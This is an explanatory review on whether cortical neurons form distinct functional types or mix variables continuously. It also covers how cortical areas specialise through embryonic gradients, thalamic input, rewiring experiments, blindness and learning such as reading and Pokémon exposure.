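Neurons that mix variables nonlinearly may or may not form types. A population could contain a thousand neurons selective for red circles and a thousand selective for blue squares. All of them would be mixed, and they would form two clear groups. For this reason, Kaufman, Benna and colleagues (2022) treat the two properties separately in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*.

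In 2014 David Raposo, Matthew Kaufman and Anne Churchland found no separate groups among neurons in the posterior parietal cortex of rats, and described the population as category-free. The rats judged whether a series of clicks or flashes was fast or slow and reported their judgment by choosing a side. The neurons responded to the choice and to the kind of stimulus in widely varying proportions.

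Junya Hirokawa, Adam Kepecs and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2019 for the rat's orbitofrontal cortex. Their rats used smells to choose a side, for rewards of different sizes. A clustering method that didn't rely on theories of decision-making sorted the neurons into groups, and each group's responses matched one variable in a model of the rats' choices, such as confidence. Neurons projecting to the striatum, a deeper brain region that helps select actions, mainly carried a single variable, the overall value of the expected outcome. Knowing where neurons projected revealed order that might not have been visible in the responses of unlabelled neurons, as in the piriform cortex, where a neuron's output correlated with its position and gene expression.

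The studies differed in area and task, so both could be right. They also used different definitions of a population without types.

### What the clustering tests assume

To look for types, researchers describe each neuron by a list of numbers, one for its response to each condition or variable, and treat the list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Neurons of the same type form a clump, while a population without types forms a single cloud. Any finite sample contains some clumps by chance, so a test for types needs a null model of the single cloud for comparison.

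| Test | Evidence for types | Null model |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRS (Raposo and colleagues) | Small angles between each neuron's profile and its nearest neighbours' | Profiles pointing in all directions equally |
| ePAIRS (Hirokawa and colleagues) | The same angles | One Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud, stretched like the data |
| Silhouette test (Posani and colleagues) | Compact clusters far from one another | One Gaussian cloud with the data's mean and covariance |

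The PAIRS null assumes that no direction is more common than another. If most neurons in an area respond more to the animal's choice than to anything else, their profiles lie closer together than the null predicts, even without separate groups. The Gaussian nulls allow profiles to vary more in some directions than in others, but they assume that a population without types has a Gaussian distribution. If most neurons are weakly tuned and a few are very strongly tuned to one variable each, the distribution has long tails, and the test may count these tails as clusters even though neurons fill the whole range between weak and strong tuning. The test can also miss groups that are small or overlap heavily, because they can look much like one Gaussian cloud.

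### One task across the mouse cortex

In *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied one test to recordings from 43 regions of mouse cortex. This avoids comparing results from different animals, tasks and methods. *Nature* published a revised version in 2026 as *Rarely categorical and highly separable*. The data came from the International Brain Laboratory, whose members all train mice on the same task. A striped pattern appears on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turns a wheel to move it to the centre and earn a drop of water. The pattern appears on the left 80% of the time in some blocks of trials and on the right 80% of the time in others, so the mouse can also use its expectations.

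For the preprint, the team fitted a statistical model to each of 13,733 neurons. The model predicted the neuron's activity from eight variables: the type of block, the side and contrast of the pattern, the mouse's choice, the outcome, wheel speed, whisker movement and licking. The sizes of the eight fitted effects were the neuron's profile. On average, the model explained 16% of the variation in activity. The team left out neurons if the model didn't predict their activity noticeably better than the time course of an average trial did.

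An algorithm called *k*-means then sorted the profiles from each region into clusters. The silhouette score measures how distinct the clusters are. For one neuron, it is

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

where *a* is the neuron's average distance from members of its own cluster and *b* its distance from the nearest other cluster. A neuron with *a* = 2 and *b* = 5 scores 0.6, and one midway between two clusters scores about 0. Since *k*-means will divide even a smooth cloud into clusters, the team generated many Gaussian clouds, clustered them in the same way, and expressed the real score as a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeded the average of the artificial ones.

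They tested only the regions with at least 50 well-fitted neurons, about 20 of the 43. Three passed: the primary visual cortex, the primary auditory cortex and the forelimb part of the primary somatosensory cortex. The team then grouped the regions that had failed into modules of strongly interconnected regions and pooled the neurons within each module.

| Neurons tested together | More clustered than the Gaussian cloud? |
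|---|---|
| Single regions | 3 of about 20 |
| Somatomotor module | Yes (z about 7) |
| Medial module | Yes (z about 5) |
| Lateral module | No |
| Prefrontal module | No |
| All the non-clustered regions | Yes |

Even the significant clusters were not well separated, and they didn't correspond to simple functions, such as one group of cells for vision and another for movement. In the primary visual cortex, they depended on whisker movement, contrast, choice and the type of block.

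Differences between regions moderately followed anatomy. More strongly connected regions had more similar average profiles (rank correlation 0.45), and clustering declined from sensory areas towards areas more involved in cognition (correlation −0.63). *Deciphering neuronal variability across states reveals dynamic sensory encoding* reports a similar pattern in the mouse visual system. Stimulus features were the best predictor of activity for 39.6% of neurons in V1 but 21.3% in the anteromedial area, which is higher in the hierarchy. The share of neurons affected by both stimulus and behaviour rose from 7.7% in V1 to 18.6% in the anteromedial area.

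The Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades* reports that the team could predict a neuron's module from its responses with "surprising accuracy". The announcement gives no figure, so the strength of the prediction is hard to judge. *Neurons throughout the brain embed robust signatures of their anatomical location* supports the general idea with evidence from the timing of neurons' spikes, but timing may reflect the properties of a region's cells more than what those cells represent.

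### Clusters and the dimension of the code

In a table of responses with a row for each neuron and a column for each condition, comparing rows shows which neurons respond alike, and comparing columns shows which conditions evoke similar responses across the population. The two comparisons are mathematically linked. If every neuron in an area belonged to one of four types, and all neurons of the same type responded identically, the area's responses could have no more than four dimensions, however many conditions were tested.

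Posani and colleagues worked out what happens when the types are looser. They used the measure of dimension from the fly studies, also called the participation ratio. For *k* clusters at random positions and *M* conditions, its maximum is

PRₘₐₓ = *Mk*(1 + *σ*²)² / [1 + *M* + *k*(1 + *σ*²)²]

where *σ* is the spread of neurons within a cluster relative to the spread of the cluster centres. With 16 conditions and four perfectly tight clusters (*σ* = 0), the maximum is 64/21, or about 3. If neurons vary as much within clusters as the centres do (*σ* = 1), it rises to 256/33, or about 7.8. Diversity within a type therefore raises the dimension even when the number of types stays the same.

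In the recordings, the team combined four two-valued variables (side, contrast, block and whisker movement) into 16 conditions. Regions with higher silhouette scores had lower dimension, with a correlation of −0.75. Part of this correlation is expected because both quantities are computed from the same table. The better evidence for the theory is that its predictions were close to the measured values. The slope relating them was 1.03, and perfect agreement would give 1, although the standard error was 0.28.

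The participation ratio measures how evenly the variation is spread, not how many distinctions a readout can make. If four conditions lie along a straight line, a readout can make only one of the three possible divisions into pairs. Moving two of the conditions slightly off the line can make all three divisions possible, if the shift is larger than the noise, while hardly changing the participation ratio. Shattering dimensionality measures these distinctions directly, as the fraction of such divisions that a linear classifier can make on trials it was not trained on.

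For this measure, the team first merged any conditions that a region's activity did not distinguish. This left 5 to 16 conditions, with more in cognitive regions. They then tried 200 random divisions of these conditions and counted a division as successful if the classifier was right at least 65% of the time, where chance was 50%. Nearly every region scored above 0.9 out of 1.

Two regions can both score close to 1 while one supports hundreds of times as many distinctions as the other, because six conditions can be split into equal halves in 10 ways and sixteen in 6,435. Merging the conditions a region doesn't distinguish also removes some of the divisions it would fail. The regions therefore use nearly all the flexibility available for the conditions they represent, but the sensory regions in this task represented fewer conditions.

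The diversity of neurons' responses within a cortical area may be what a circuit has by default, with no need for evolution or learning to favour it. *Rarely categorical, highly separable neural representations along the cortical hierarchy* (Posani, 2026) notes that random connections followed by a nonlinear response already produce high-dimensional activity, as they do in models of the fly's Kenyon cells. The preprint's recordings therefore don't establish its conclusion that cortical circuits "prioritize diversity over categorical structure".

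### What the test could have missed

The mice did one simple task, often after a lot of training. Two types of neuron could respond identically to the wheel and the striped pattern and differ only when the mouse fights, eats or learns a new rule. Posani and colleagues call this their main limitation, and cite models by Alexis Dubreuil, Srdjan Ostojic and colleagues in which recurrent networks needed distinct groups of units for complex tasks but not simple ones. Fusi also said in The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* that neurons might respond differently in more emotional, real-world situations.

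Testing too few stimuli can also suggest types that don't exist. *Rethinking category-selectivity in human visual cortex* (2024) argues that this has happened with regions said to respond to a single category, such as faces. When researchers show a broader range of images, the responses are typically graded, often with no abrupt change between faces and other objects. However, *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex* reports distinct clusters of tuning inside such regions. Both rely largely on brain imaging, where each data point averages over many neurons, so neither can show whether individual neurons form types.

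Measurement noise can also hide types, because error in the estimated profiles spreads each type out until real groups merge into one cloud. Sample size affects the comparison between regions and modules. The same slight clustering gives a higher z-score with more neurons, because chance varies less in a large sample, and a pooled module has more neurons than any of its regions. Some of the order at the larger scale could therefore be weak clustering already present within regions. Testing random subsets of a module, each no bigger than a single region, would help separate the effect of sample size from structure that exists only at the larger scale. It is somewhat reassuring that the prefrontal module showed no significant clustering even after pooling.

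The electrodes also did not record which genes the neurons expressed or where they sent their output, so they could not have separated out the striatum-projecting neurons from which Hirokawa's group got its clearest result. The failure to find types in unlabelled neurons therefore doesn't contradict that result. However, molecular types need not correspond to separate types of response. In 2022 the laboratory of Kenneth Harris and Matteo Carandini measured activity and gene expression in inhibitory neurons of the mouse visual cortex, and found that how a neuron's activity changed with the animal's state depended on its position along a continuous axis of gene expression.

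### The case for specialists

Supporters of specialised neurons can point to decades of work on economic choice. In *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026) describe three groups of neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys. One group encodes the value of a particular offer, another encodes the value of the chosen option, and the third encodes which good the monkey chooses. They trained 20 artificial recurrent networks on several choice tasks and found all three kinds of response. Most task-related units had mixed selectivity, but each unit in a small "expert" subset encoded a single variable.

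Specialists and generalists could coexist in this way in the brain. But the experts appeared as a distinct group only after a strict selection for strong tuning, which can exaggerate the division. If one variable explains nearly all of a unit's activity, little is left for an unrelated variable to explain, so the selected units tend to seem to encode only one variable even when they come from the end of a continuum. Benjamin Hayden, a neuroscientist at Baylor College of Medicine, told The Transmitter that his group's work on risky choices had found a diverse population and no separate cluster of value neurons.

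A better objection is that some mixed selectivity is an artefact of behaviour. If a mouse always runs fast in one corner, a neuron tuned only to speed will also seem tuned to that corner. *INTENSE* (2026) traced about 40% of the apparent mixed selectivity in hippocampal recordings to correlations between behavioural variables. Posani and colleagues fitted their eight variables together, which reduces the problem but can't remove it entirely. A well-trained mouse nearly always turns the wheel in the direction the pattern requires, so the pattern's side, the choice and the wheel movement are hard to tell apart.

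Correlated behaviour is unlikely to fully explain the absence of types, since other tasks give similar results. *The geometry of cognition* (2026) reviews recordings from the secondary somatosensory and dorsal premotor cortices of monkeys. Signals for different parts of the task occupied separate directions of population activity, yet the neurons' response profiles formed a continuum. A readout could therefore extract separate signals even though the cells did not form separate groups. In some regions, however, different neurons do carry different signals. *Mesoscale functional architecture in medial posterior parietal cortex* reports that signals about a mouse's posture and its recent history appeared in different neurons of the same region.

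### Diverse responses can still be orderly

The absence of types does not establish randomness, because responses can vary continuously and still be ordered. In the cat's visual cortex, preferred orientations vary continuously through 180 degrees, so a clustering test on them alone could find no types, yet a neuron's position predicts its preferred orientation very well. A continuous variable such as birth date, depth in the cortex or gene expression could likewise determine how a neuron responds in a population without types. Posani and colleagues accept this, and say that their results require responses to be sufficiently diverse but not completely random.

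Work on other species suggests a similar difference between scales. In 2024 Meenakshi Khosla, Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues tested whether rotating the axes of the population's responses in human and monkey sensory cortex would make a difference. They found preferred axes, shared between individuals, at the scale of whole visual and auditory regions. A preliminary analysis within category-selective visual regions did not find such axes, but human brain imaging may be too coarse to detect them.

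In mice, there is good evidence that regions differ in what their neurons respond to. There is also good evidence, for this one task, that neurons within most of the tested regions don't form well-separated types. It remains unknown whether chance determines each neuron's place within its region's cloud, because all the recordings came from mice that had already learned the task. To find out, an experimenter would have to record the same neurons before and after training, identify their genes and output targets, and test whether anything measured before training predicted what each neuron came to represent.

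## How cortical areas come to specialise by input and by learning

Neurons in different cortical regions respond to different things. These differences could come from genes active in the embryo, from the axons that bring signals into each region, or from what the animal later sees, hears and does. Experimenters have tried to separate these influences by redirecting axons, removing eyes and teaching animals categories that their ancestors never encountered.

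### Gradients and thalamic axons in the embryo

In 1988 Pasko Rakic proposed the protomap hypothesis, in which the dividing cells that produce the cortex's neurons already differ from place to place, and each neuron inherits a rough area identity from the cell that produced it. *Multiple Functions of the Dmrt Genes* describes two of the proteins involved, Pax6 and Emx2, which suppress each other. Pax6 is most concentrated towards the front and outer side of the embryonic cortex, and Emx2 towards the back and midline. High levels of Pax6 favour the areas at the front and side, while high levels of Emx2 favour those at the back, where the visual cortex develops.

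A smooth gradient can produce a border if cells respond differently above and below some threshold. Suppose a signal spreads from the front of the cortex, and its concentration at distance *x* is

*c*(*x*) = *c*₀ e^(−*x*/*λ*)

where *c*₀ is the concentration at the source and *λ* is the distance over which it falls to 37%. If cells become one area above a concentration *θ* and another area below it, the border lies at *x* = *λ* ln(*c*₀/*θ*). With *λ* = 1 mm and a source ten times as strong as the threshold, the border is 2.3 mm from the front. Doubling the source moves it back to 3.0 mm.

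In 2001 Tomomi Fukuchi-Shimogori and Elizabeth Grove added FGF8, a signalling protein that the front of the cortex normally releases, to the cortex of mouse embryos. Extra FGF8 at the front pushed the whisker area backwards, and a second source at the back produced a partial duplicate of that area. A gradient of such a protein can set the position and size of an area, but it is far too coarse to pick out individual neurons.

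Dennis O'Leary took nearly the opposite view in 1989. In his protocortex hypothesis, the young cortex is a uniform sheet, and its areas acquire their identities from axons from the thalamus that carry signals from the different senses. Two years later he and Bradley Schlaggar transplanted visual cortex from rat embryos into the touch area of newborn rats, where it developed the barrels typical of whisker cortex. But in 1999 another group found that in mutant mice whose thalamic axons fail to reach the cortex, gene activity at birth still differed between regions in the normal way.

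Most researchers now accept parts of both hypotheses. According to *Mapping arealisation of the visual cortex of non-primate species*, genes active within the cortex give each area its initial identity, and axons from the thalamus then refine its borders and establish its function.

Human tissue also shows signs of both processes. Qian, Coleman and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial transcriptomics reveals human cortical layer and area specification*, mapped gene activity in more than 18 million individual cells of the human fetal cortex. In most areas, the mixture of neuron subtypes changed gradually from front to back, as the protomap hypothesis predicts. But it changed abruptly between V1 and the neighbouring visual area, V2. This border was absent in the 18th week of pregnancy and present in the 20th, when the two areas still looked identical under an ordinary microscope.

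The border between V1 and V2 did not appear in dividing cells or in neurons still migrating into the cortex, so V1 and V2 neurons must have diverged after they arrived. Thalamic axons reach the human cortex by about the 14th week and could have caused this divergence. V1 also showed signs of unusually early synapse formation, which fits this explanation, but nobody can test it experimentally in people.

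Animal experiments provide more direct evidence. *Two gradients, one cortex* (Paxinos and Kassem, 2026) describes how Tsyporin and colleagues deleted either of two genes from the developing cortex. Thalamic axons then failed to connect with it. A molecular marker of sensory areas disappeared, and a marker of association areas spread. This suggests that cortex may develop into association areas, which combine information from several sources, wherever no sensory axons arrive. However, the deleted genes probably affect cortical neurons in other ways too, so the missing axons may not fully explain the result.

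### Activity before and after the eyes open

Thalamic axons carry signals before the senses work. Waves of activity sweep across the retina before birth, and because neighbouring retinal cells fire together, their axons can strengthen synapses onto the same targets. According to *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, these waves refine maps that molecular gradients have already begun. In 2019 Noelia Antón-Bolaños, Guillermina López-Bendito and colleagues disrupted similar waves in the thalamus of mouse embryos, and the whisker area of the cortex did not develop a normal map.

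Removing a newborn mouse's eyes stops the retinal waves and prevents later vision. *Bilateral enucleation alters gene expression and intraneocortical connections in the mouse* reports that this changes gene activity and wiring within the cortex. In 2024 Xiaoyin Chen, Anthony Zador and colleagues examined the effect on the identity of whole areas. They measured the activity of about 100 genes in more than four million cortical neurons and recorded each neuron's position. In normal mice, the mixture of cell types in a piece of cortex was a good predictor of its area. Areas with similar mixtures formed larger modules, which overlapped with groups of strongly connected areas.

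When the group removed both eyes at birth, the mixtures in the visual areas became more like those of neighbouring areas in the same module. The eyes therefore help to make visual areas distinct from these neighbours, but visual cortex doesn't become motor cortex without them. The operation also removed the retinal waves, so the experiment cannot show how much of the change came from losing sight. Qian and colleagues cite other rodent experiments in which disrupting visual input made V1 neurons more like those of V2, so V1 seems to need its input to keep its identity.

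### A common circuit with regional variations

The neocortex is the six-layered cortex that covers most of the human brain. In 1978 Vernon Mountcastle, who had discovered columns in the touch area of the cat, proposed that the whole neocortex repeats the same basic circuit. Signals from the thalamus arrive mainly in layer 4, pass to the layers above, and leave the area largely from layers 2/3, 5 and 6. On this view, the visual and auditory areas do different things mainly because they connect to different places.

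Early cell counts seemed to support him. In 1980 Rockel, Hiorns and Powell counted about 110 neurons in a narrow strip through the depth of the cortex in each of several areas and species. The exception was V1 in primates, which had about two and a half times as many. Later work found more variation, and *Systematic, balancing gradients in neuron density and number across the primate isocortex* describes this variation as gradual across the cortical surface.

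Areas also differ in their cells. Guy Elston found that the average pyramidal cell in macaque prefrontal cortex has more than ten times as many dendritic spines as one in V1. In 2018 Bosiljka Tasic, Hongkui Zeng and colleagues compared gene activity in V1 and a frontal motor area of mice. Nearly all types of inhibitory neuron were present in both areas, but most types of excitatory neuron were present in only one.

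These findings rule out the same circuit in every cortical area. They are compatible with a weaker version of Mountcastle's idea, in which areas learn in the same way but differ in settings such as cell density, layer thickness and the number of synapses per cell. Gradual variation fits this version, since unrelated circuits would be unlikely to blend into one another. But a supporter could call almost any difference between areas a setting. The idea becomes testable when it predicts that an area given another area's input will develop responses like those of the other area.

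### Sending visual signals to the auditory cortex

*Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) tested this prediction in ferrets, which are born with very immature brains. Shortly after birth, the experimenters destroyed some of the usual targets of axons from the eyes and cut the auditory thalamus off from its normal input. Axons from the eyes then grew into the auditory thalamus, which relayed their signals to the primary auditory cortex, or A1. The operation left the connections between the thalamus and the cortex intact.

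The group later showed striped patterns to four rewired ferrets and imaged activity in A1. They also injected a tracer into A1 to see which other parts of it connected to the injection site.

| Measure | Normal A1 | Rewired A1 | Normal V1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to stripes | None detected | Sharply tuned to orientation | Sharply tuned to orientation |
| Pinwheel centres per square millimetre | No map | 1.1 | 4.5 |
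| Patches of connected cells per injection | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Regularity of the patches | Low | Intermediate | High |

Individual neurons in rewired A1 were about as selective for orientation as those in V1. The rewired neurons also formed an orientation map, but its patches were larger and less regularly arranged than V1's. Changing the input was therefore enough to create normal tuning in single cells but not a normal map. The difference between the maps may be due to the tissue of A1 itself or to the redirected axons, which came from a different mixture of retinal cells than the one that normally supplies V1.

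*Connectivity-based structural and functional parcellation of the human cortex* notes that the cells of the rewired auditory thalamus kept their normal arrangement, although the incoming axons from the two eyes separated from each other, as they do in the visual thalamus.

Sur's laboratory also tested whether the ferrets could see with the rewired pathway. The experimenters rewired one side of the brain, trained the ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds, and then showed lights in the part of the visual field that only the rewired pathway served. The ferrets responded as they had learned to respond to light. Damaging the visual thalamus on that side made little difference, but damaging the rewired A1 largely eliminated the response. The ferrets could also use the pathway to distinguish coarse stripes from fine ones, though less sharply than with normal vision.

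### Whether rewired areas gain a new function

Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, argue that such experiments do not show an area taking on a new function. To show this, they require that the area receive a new kind of input (or, in motor cortex, send a new kind of output), that it perform a computation it does not perform in a normal brain, and that the animal use the result. The rewired ferrets meet the first requirement because of the surgery, and the orientation map may meet the second. But detecting a light doesn't require orientation tuning, so Makin and Krakauer conclude that the ferrets' behaviour does not meet the third.

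This objection is weaker than it first appears, because telling coarse stripes from fine ones takes more than detecting light. Hamsters that had undergone a similar operation also learned to tell horizontal stripes from vertical ones, and removing their auditory cortex eliminated this ability. Makin and Krakauer's other point is stronger. They argue that A1 and V1 may already process their inputs in similar ways, so that visual signals use an operation that A1 performs anyway. Nobody knows the answer to their question of whether the result would have been the same if the surgeons had sent the signals to the prefrontal cortex.

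Their explanation is close to the weaker version of Mountcastle's idea, because two areas that share a circuit could swap inputs without either needing a new capacity. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether "new" means something an area does not normally do or something it could not have done. If it means something the area could not have done, almost any successful rewiring would count as evidence that the area already had the capacity.

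Makin and Krakauer also warn that maps can exaggerate change. Suppose a neuron fires ten times a second for the right eye and eight times for the left. A map that colours each neuron by its stronger eye will show it as a right-eye neuron. If closing the right eye reduces the right-eye response to two, the neuron will change colour even though its response to the left eye is the same as before. When Hubel and Wiesel kept one eye of a kitten closed for its first few months, nearly all the neurons they then recorded in V1 responded only to the open eye. Textbooks often describe this as the open eye taking over the other's territory, but a weaker response to the closed eye could produce the same change on a map.

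In deaf cats, auditory areas seem to keep their usual roles while using signals from a different sense. Three deaf cats were better than three hearing cats at locating lights far out in the visual field and at detecting motion. When experimenters temporarily silenced a region that hearing cats use to locate sounds, by cooling it, the deaf cats lost their advantage in locating lights. Cooling a second auditory region removed their advantage in detecting motion, while cooling A1 affected neither advantage. The contribution to vision came from higher auditory areas, some of which contain a few visually responsive neurons even in hearing cats.

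### The visual cortex of people born blind

People blind from birth show activity in their visual cortex when they read Braille or listen to speech. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two explanations. In one, each area keeps its usual task but receives the information through another sense. In the other, the young cortex is "cognitively pluripotent", meaning that an area can acquire a wide range of functions depending on its input.

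The higher visual areas provide a lot of evidence for the first explanation. One region responds to moving objects in sighted people and to moving sounds and touches in blind people. Another responds when sighted people see pictures of bodies and when blind people feel models of hands. Makin and Krakauer describe an experiment that measured how one higher region responds to many categories of object. The responses had a similar representational geometry when blind people heard sounds and when sighted people saw pictures, and the region carried some information about sounds even in sighted people.

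The evidence for the second explanation comes from language, mathematics and other tasks that have little to do with seeing. Xiao and colleagues review experiments in which parts of the visual cortex of people born blind respond more strongly when sentences are grammatically more complex or sums are harder. In one language task, people with more activity there performed better. The responses are usually stronger in people born blind than in those who lost their sight as adults, as one would expect if the cortex is most flexible early in life.

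Makin and Krakauer reply that these tasks are hard to control and that the activity may come from weak inputs that sighted people also have. Losing vision could make the cortex more sensitive to these inputs without changing what it does. Xiao and colleagues accept the three requirements as a strict definition of reorganisation, but argue that greater sensitivity alone cannot explain why the responses depend on grammar or difficulty. But a sensitive area that passively received signals from language areas might show the same dependence, so the brain imaging can't distinguish between the two explanations.

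Experimenters can test whether the activity matters by interfering with it. Magnetic pulses over the back of the head doubled blind people's errors in reading Braille. However, the effects spread to connected regions, and Makin and Krakauer point out that the same pulses over the hand's touch area were less disruptive. It would be strange if the visual cortex contributed more to touch than the touch cortex did, so the pulses may instead have disrupted language, which reading also requires.

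Children born with dense cataracts who had them removed as late as age 12 could see some things immediately and were even susceptible to visual illusions. If other functions had taken over their visual cortex, it should have been of little use for seeing. Their vision often stays poor in other respects, such as recognising individual faces, so early sight matters for more than sharp vision.

*Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks* complicates both explanations. It compares 30 blind adults, 50 blindfolded sighted adults and 475 infants, using correlations between the activity of different regions at rest. In sighted adults, the visual cortex correlated more strongly with the areas for hearing, touch and movement than with the prefrontal cortex. In blind adults, the reverse was true. The infants' secondary visual areas resembled those of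 the blind adults, and their V1 was in between those of the two adult groups.

The connections that blind adults seem to use may therefore exist from the start, as Makin and Krakauer would expect. But the typical adult pattern cannot then be fixed in advance, because it depends on seeing. The comparison between infants and adults is somewhat uncertain because the infants were asleep in the scanner.

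We can be fairly confident that higher visual areas often keep their speciality when the signals come from another sense, but less confident that V1 takes part in language. Besides lacking visual input, blind children spend years learning skills that sighted children don't need. *A unified model for cross-modal plasticity and skill acquisition* attributes the changes in their cortex partly to that learning.

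### How the brain finds a place for words

Reading is a useful test because writing is only about 5,000 years old and most people could not read until recently, so the brain can't have evolved a region for it. Yet nearly all readers have a patch of cortex on the underside of the left hemisphere, called the visual word form area, that responds more to written words than to other images. It is in much the same place in readers of English, Hebrew and Chinese.

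One possible reason is that this patch already connects to the language areas. In 2016 Zeynep Saygin, Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues tested this by scanning children at age five, before they could read, and again at age eight. At five, the children had no region that responded preferentially to words. At eight they did, and each child's connections at five predicted its location, but their responses to images at five did not. The method used to map these connections tracks water moving along bundles of axons, so it shows major routes but not individual synapses.

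In 2020 Saygin's group reported that in newborn babies, the future site of the word form area was already more closely linked to language areas than its neighbours were. Reading could not have created this link. The group measured it as a correlation in activity between regions, which may arise without a direct connection.

Two studies differ on what the cortex that responds to words did before children learned to read. In 2018 Ghislaine Dehaene-Lambertz, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues repeatedly scanned ten children during their first year at school. Words came to activate places that had previously shown only weak preferences, and the face regions did not shrink. In 2021 Marisa Nordt, Kalanit Grill-Spector and colleagues found that responses to words and faces grew over several years of childhood in places where responses to limbs declined. The second study may be better evidence that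 cortex is reassigned, but it followed normal development, so it cannot show that learning to read caused the decline in responses to limbs.

Makin and Krakauer cite an experiment in which sighted people learned to read Braille by touch and then used the word form area to do it. This suggests that the area's role doesn't depend on vision. But in 2017 Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues found that in people born blind the same area also responded to the grammar of spoken sentences, which it did much less in sighted people. Its function therefore seems to have been broader in the blind participants.

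### Trained symbols, missing faces and Pokémon

Researchers can control what monkeys learn to recognise, which they can't do with children. In 2014 Krishna Srihasam, Justin Vincent and Margaret Livingstone reported training seven young macaques intensively on three sets of shapes, which were letters and digits, Tetris-like blocks, and simple cartoon faces. Each set came to activate its own region of the inferotemporal cortex, the part of the monkey's brain most important for recognising objects.

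The monkeys learned the sets in different orders, but each set's region was in a similar place in all the monkeys. If each new set had taken over whatever cortex was free, its position should have depended on the order. The inferotemporal cortex must therefore already have had some organisation that suited particular parts of it to particular shapes. Age also mattered. In an earlier experiment by Livingstone's group, a specialised region developed in monkeys that learned symbols as juveniles but not in those that learned them as adults.

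Faces are different because monkeys and people have looked at them throughout their evolution. Both species have several regions, always in similar places, that respond more to faces than to other objects. In 2017 Michael Arcaro, Livingstone and colleagues raised three macaques without letting them see any faces; their carers wore welding masks. The monkeys did not develop face regions, but they did develop regions for other categories, such as hands, and had normal maps of the visual field. They also looked at hands more than at faces, unlike monkeys raised normally.

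Seeing faces is therefore necessary for forming or maintaining a macaque's face regions. This is harder to reconcile with experiments cited by Xiao and colleagues, in which touching models of faces activated the usual face region in people blind since birth. Perhaps blind people learn about faces in other ways, and existing connections bring that information to the same place. The species may also differ, or the monkeys may have had less contact with faces through any sense than blind people have. Both results are compatible with the view that connections make a location suitable and experience determines whether a face region develops there.

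Arcaro and colleagues proposed that maps of the visual field provide the earlier organisation. These maps extend into the inferotemporal cortex, where some parts represent mainly the centre of gaze and others mainly the edges of the visual field. Infant monkeys look directly at faces, so faces repeatedly activate the parts that represent the centre. Face regions could then form in the same place in every monkey without an inherited template of a face.

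In 2019 Jesse Gomez, Michael Barnett and Grill-Spector tested a version of this idea by scanning 11 adults who had played Pokémon games intensively as children and 11 who had not. The games' characters were small, pixelated and animal-like, and children saw them in the centre of their visual field on the small screen of a hand-held console. The experienced players had a distinct pattern of response to Pokémon in the higher visual cortex, in a part that favours the centre of gaze. The way they had looked at the characters as children predicted this location better than the characters' straight edges, apparent size or resemblance to animals did.

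The players had chosen to play so much Pokémon as children, so they may have differed from the others in unmeasured ways. The monkey experiments don't have this weakness, and they also indicate that a new category's position is predictable. They don't establish how far that position depends on seeing the objects at the centre of gaze, on the objects' shapes or on connections to the rest of the brain. These factors occur together in normal experience. For example, people look straight at words, words are made of thin lines, and readers need to connect them to speech.

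### Mixed features inside face, body and scene areas

The regularity weakens when researchers look inside a specialised area. For *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex*, the researchers used scans of four people who had each looked at 10,000 photographs. They analysed areas that prefer faces, bodies or scenes by breaking down the response of each voxel, a cube of tissue 1.8 mm across, into a sum of simpler parts:

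*X*ᵢᵥ ≈ Σ *W*ᵢ*d* *H**d*ᵥ

Here *X*ᵢᵥ is the response of voxel *v* to image *i*, *W*ᵢ*d* is how strongly feature *d* is present in the image, and *H**d*ᵥ is how much that feature contributes to the voxel's response. *W* and *H* cannot be negative. If a photograph scores 2 for faces and 1 for food, and a voxel has weights of 0.5 and 0.2 for those features, the predicted response is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.2 = 1.2. The method found the features from the data, and people then named each one by looking at the images that scored highest on it.

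| Area's preferred category | Features shared by all four people | Share of response variation explained | Examples outside the preferred category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 8 | 33% | Food, text |
| Bodies | 20 | 39% | Transport, indoor scenes |
| Scenes | 10 | 29% | Food, people |

The voxels that preferred faces most strongly were not tuned to noticeably fewer features than the others, and the same was true in the body and scene areas. The mixture therefore did not come only from weakly specialised tissue at the edges. Some features that clustered within one area also continued into others. For instance, a text feature found in the face area extended into the word form area.

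The features most closely related to an area's preferred category were the most consistent between people. Features from other categories were less consistent, and there was a larger set of features that the researchers could not match reliably across all four people. We would expect this pattern if an area's position and main speciality are regular and its finer contents depend more on the individual. But measurement noise would also make weaker features harder to match, and four people are too few to separate the two explanations.

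This mosaic also does not show that neurons are in random positions. A voxel of that size can contain more than 100,000 neurons, so one that responds to both faces and food might contain separate cells for each, cells that respond to both, or a fine-scale map of the two. In 2006 Doris Tsao, Livingstone and colleagues recorded individual neurons in one of the macaque's face regions and found that 97% of the visually responsive ones preferred faces. In that region at least, specialisation for faces extended down to single cells, although cells in such regions differ in which facial features they respond to.

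### What input, connectivity and learning each determine

The embryo's gradients determine roughly where areas lie and how large they are. Input then strongly affects neurons' tuning, as the rewired ferrets show, and helps keep related areas distinct. It has less effect on the map's layout and on which module an area belongs to.

Long-range connections seem to limit which learned functions an area can take on. In children who could not yet read, these connections predicted where a region responding to words would later form. They may also explain why higher visual areas keep their specialisations in blind people. Whether a region specialised for a category appears at all depends on learning, at least for symbols, Pokémon and, in macaques, faces. Maps of the visual field help explain why these regions appear in similar places in different individuals.

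These influences make the large-scale arrangement fairly predictable without making it innate. Someone who knew a five-year-old's brain connections, and that the child would soon learn an invented alphabet, could make a good guess about which patch of cortex would come to prefer its letters. They would still have almost no idea which neurons in that patch would respond to a particular letter.

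## What stays constant when the active neurons change

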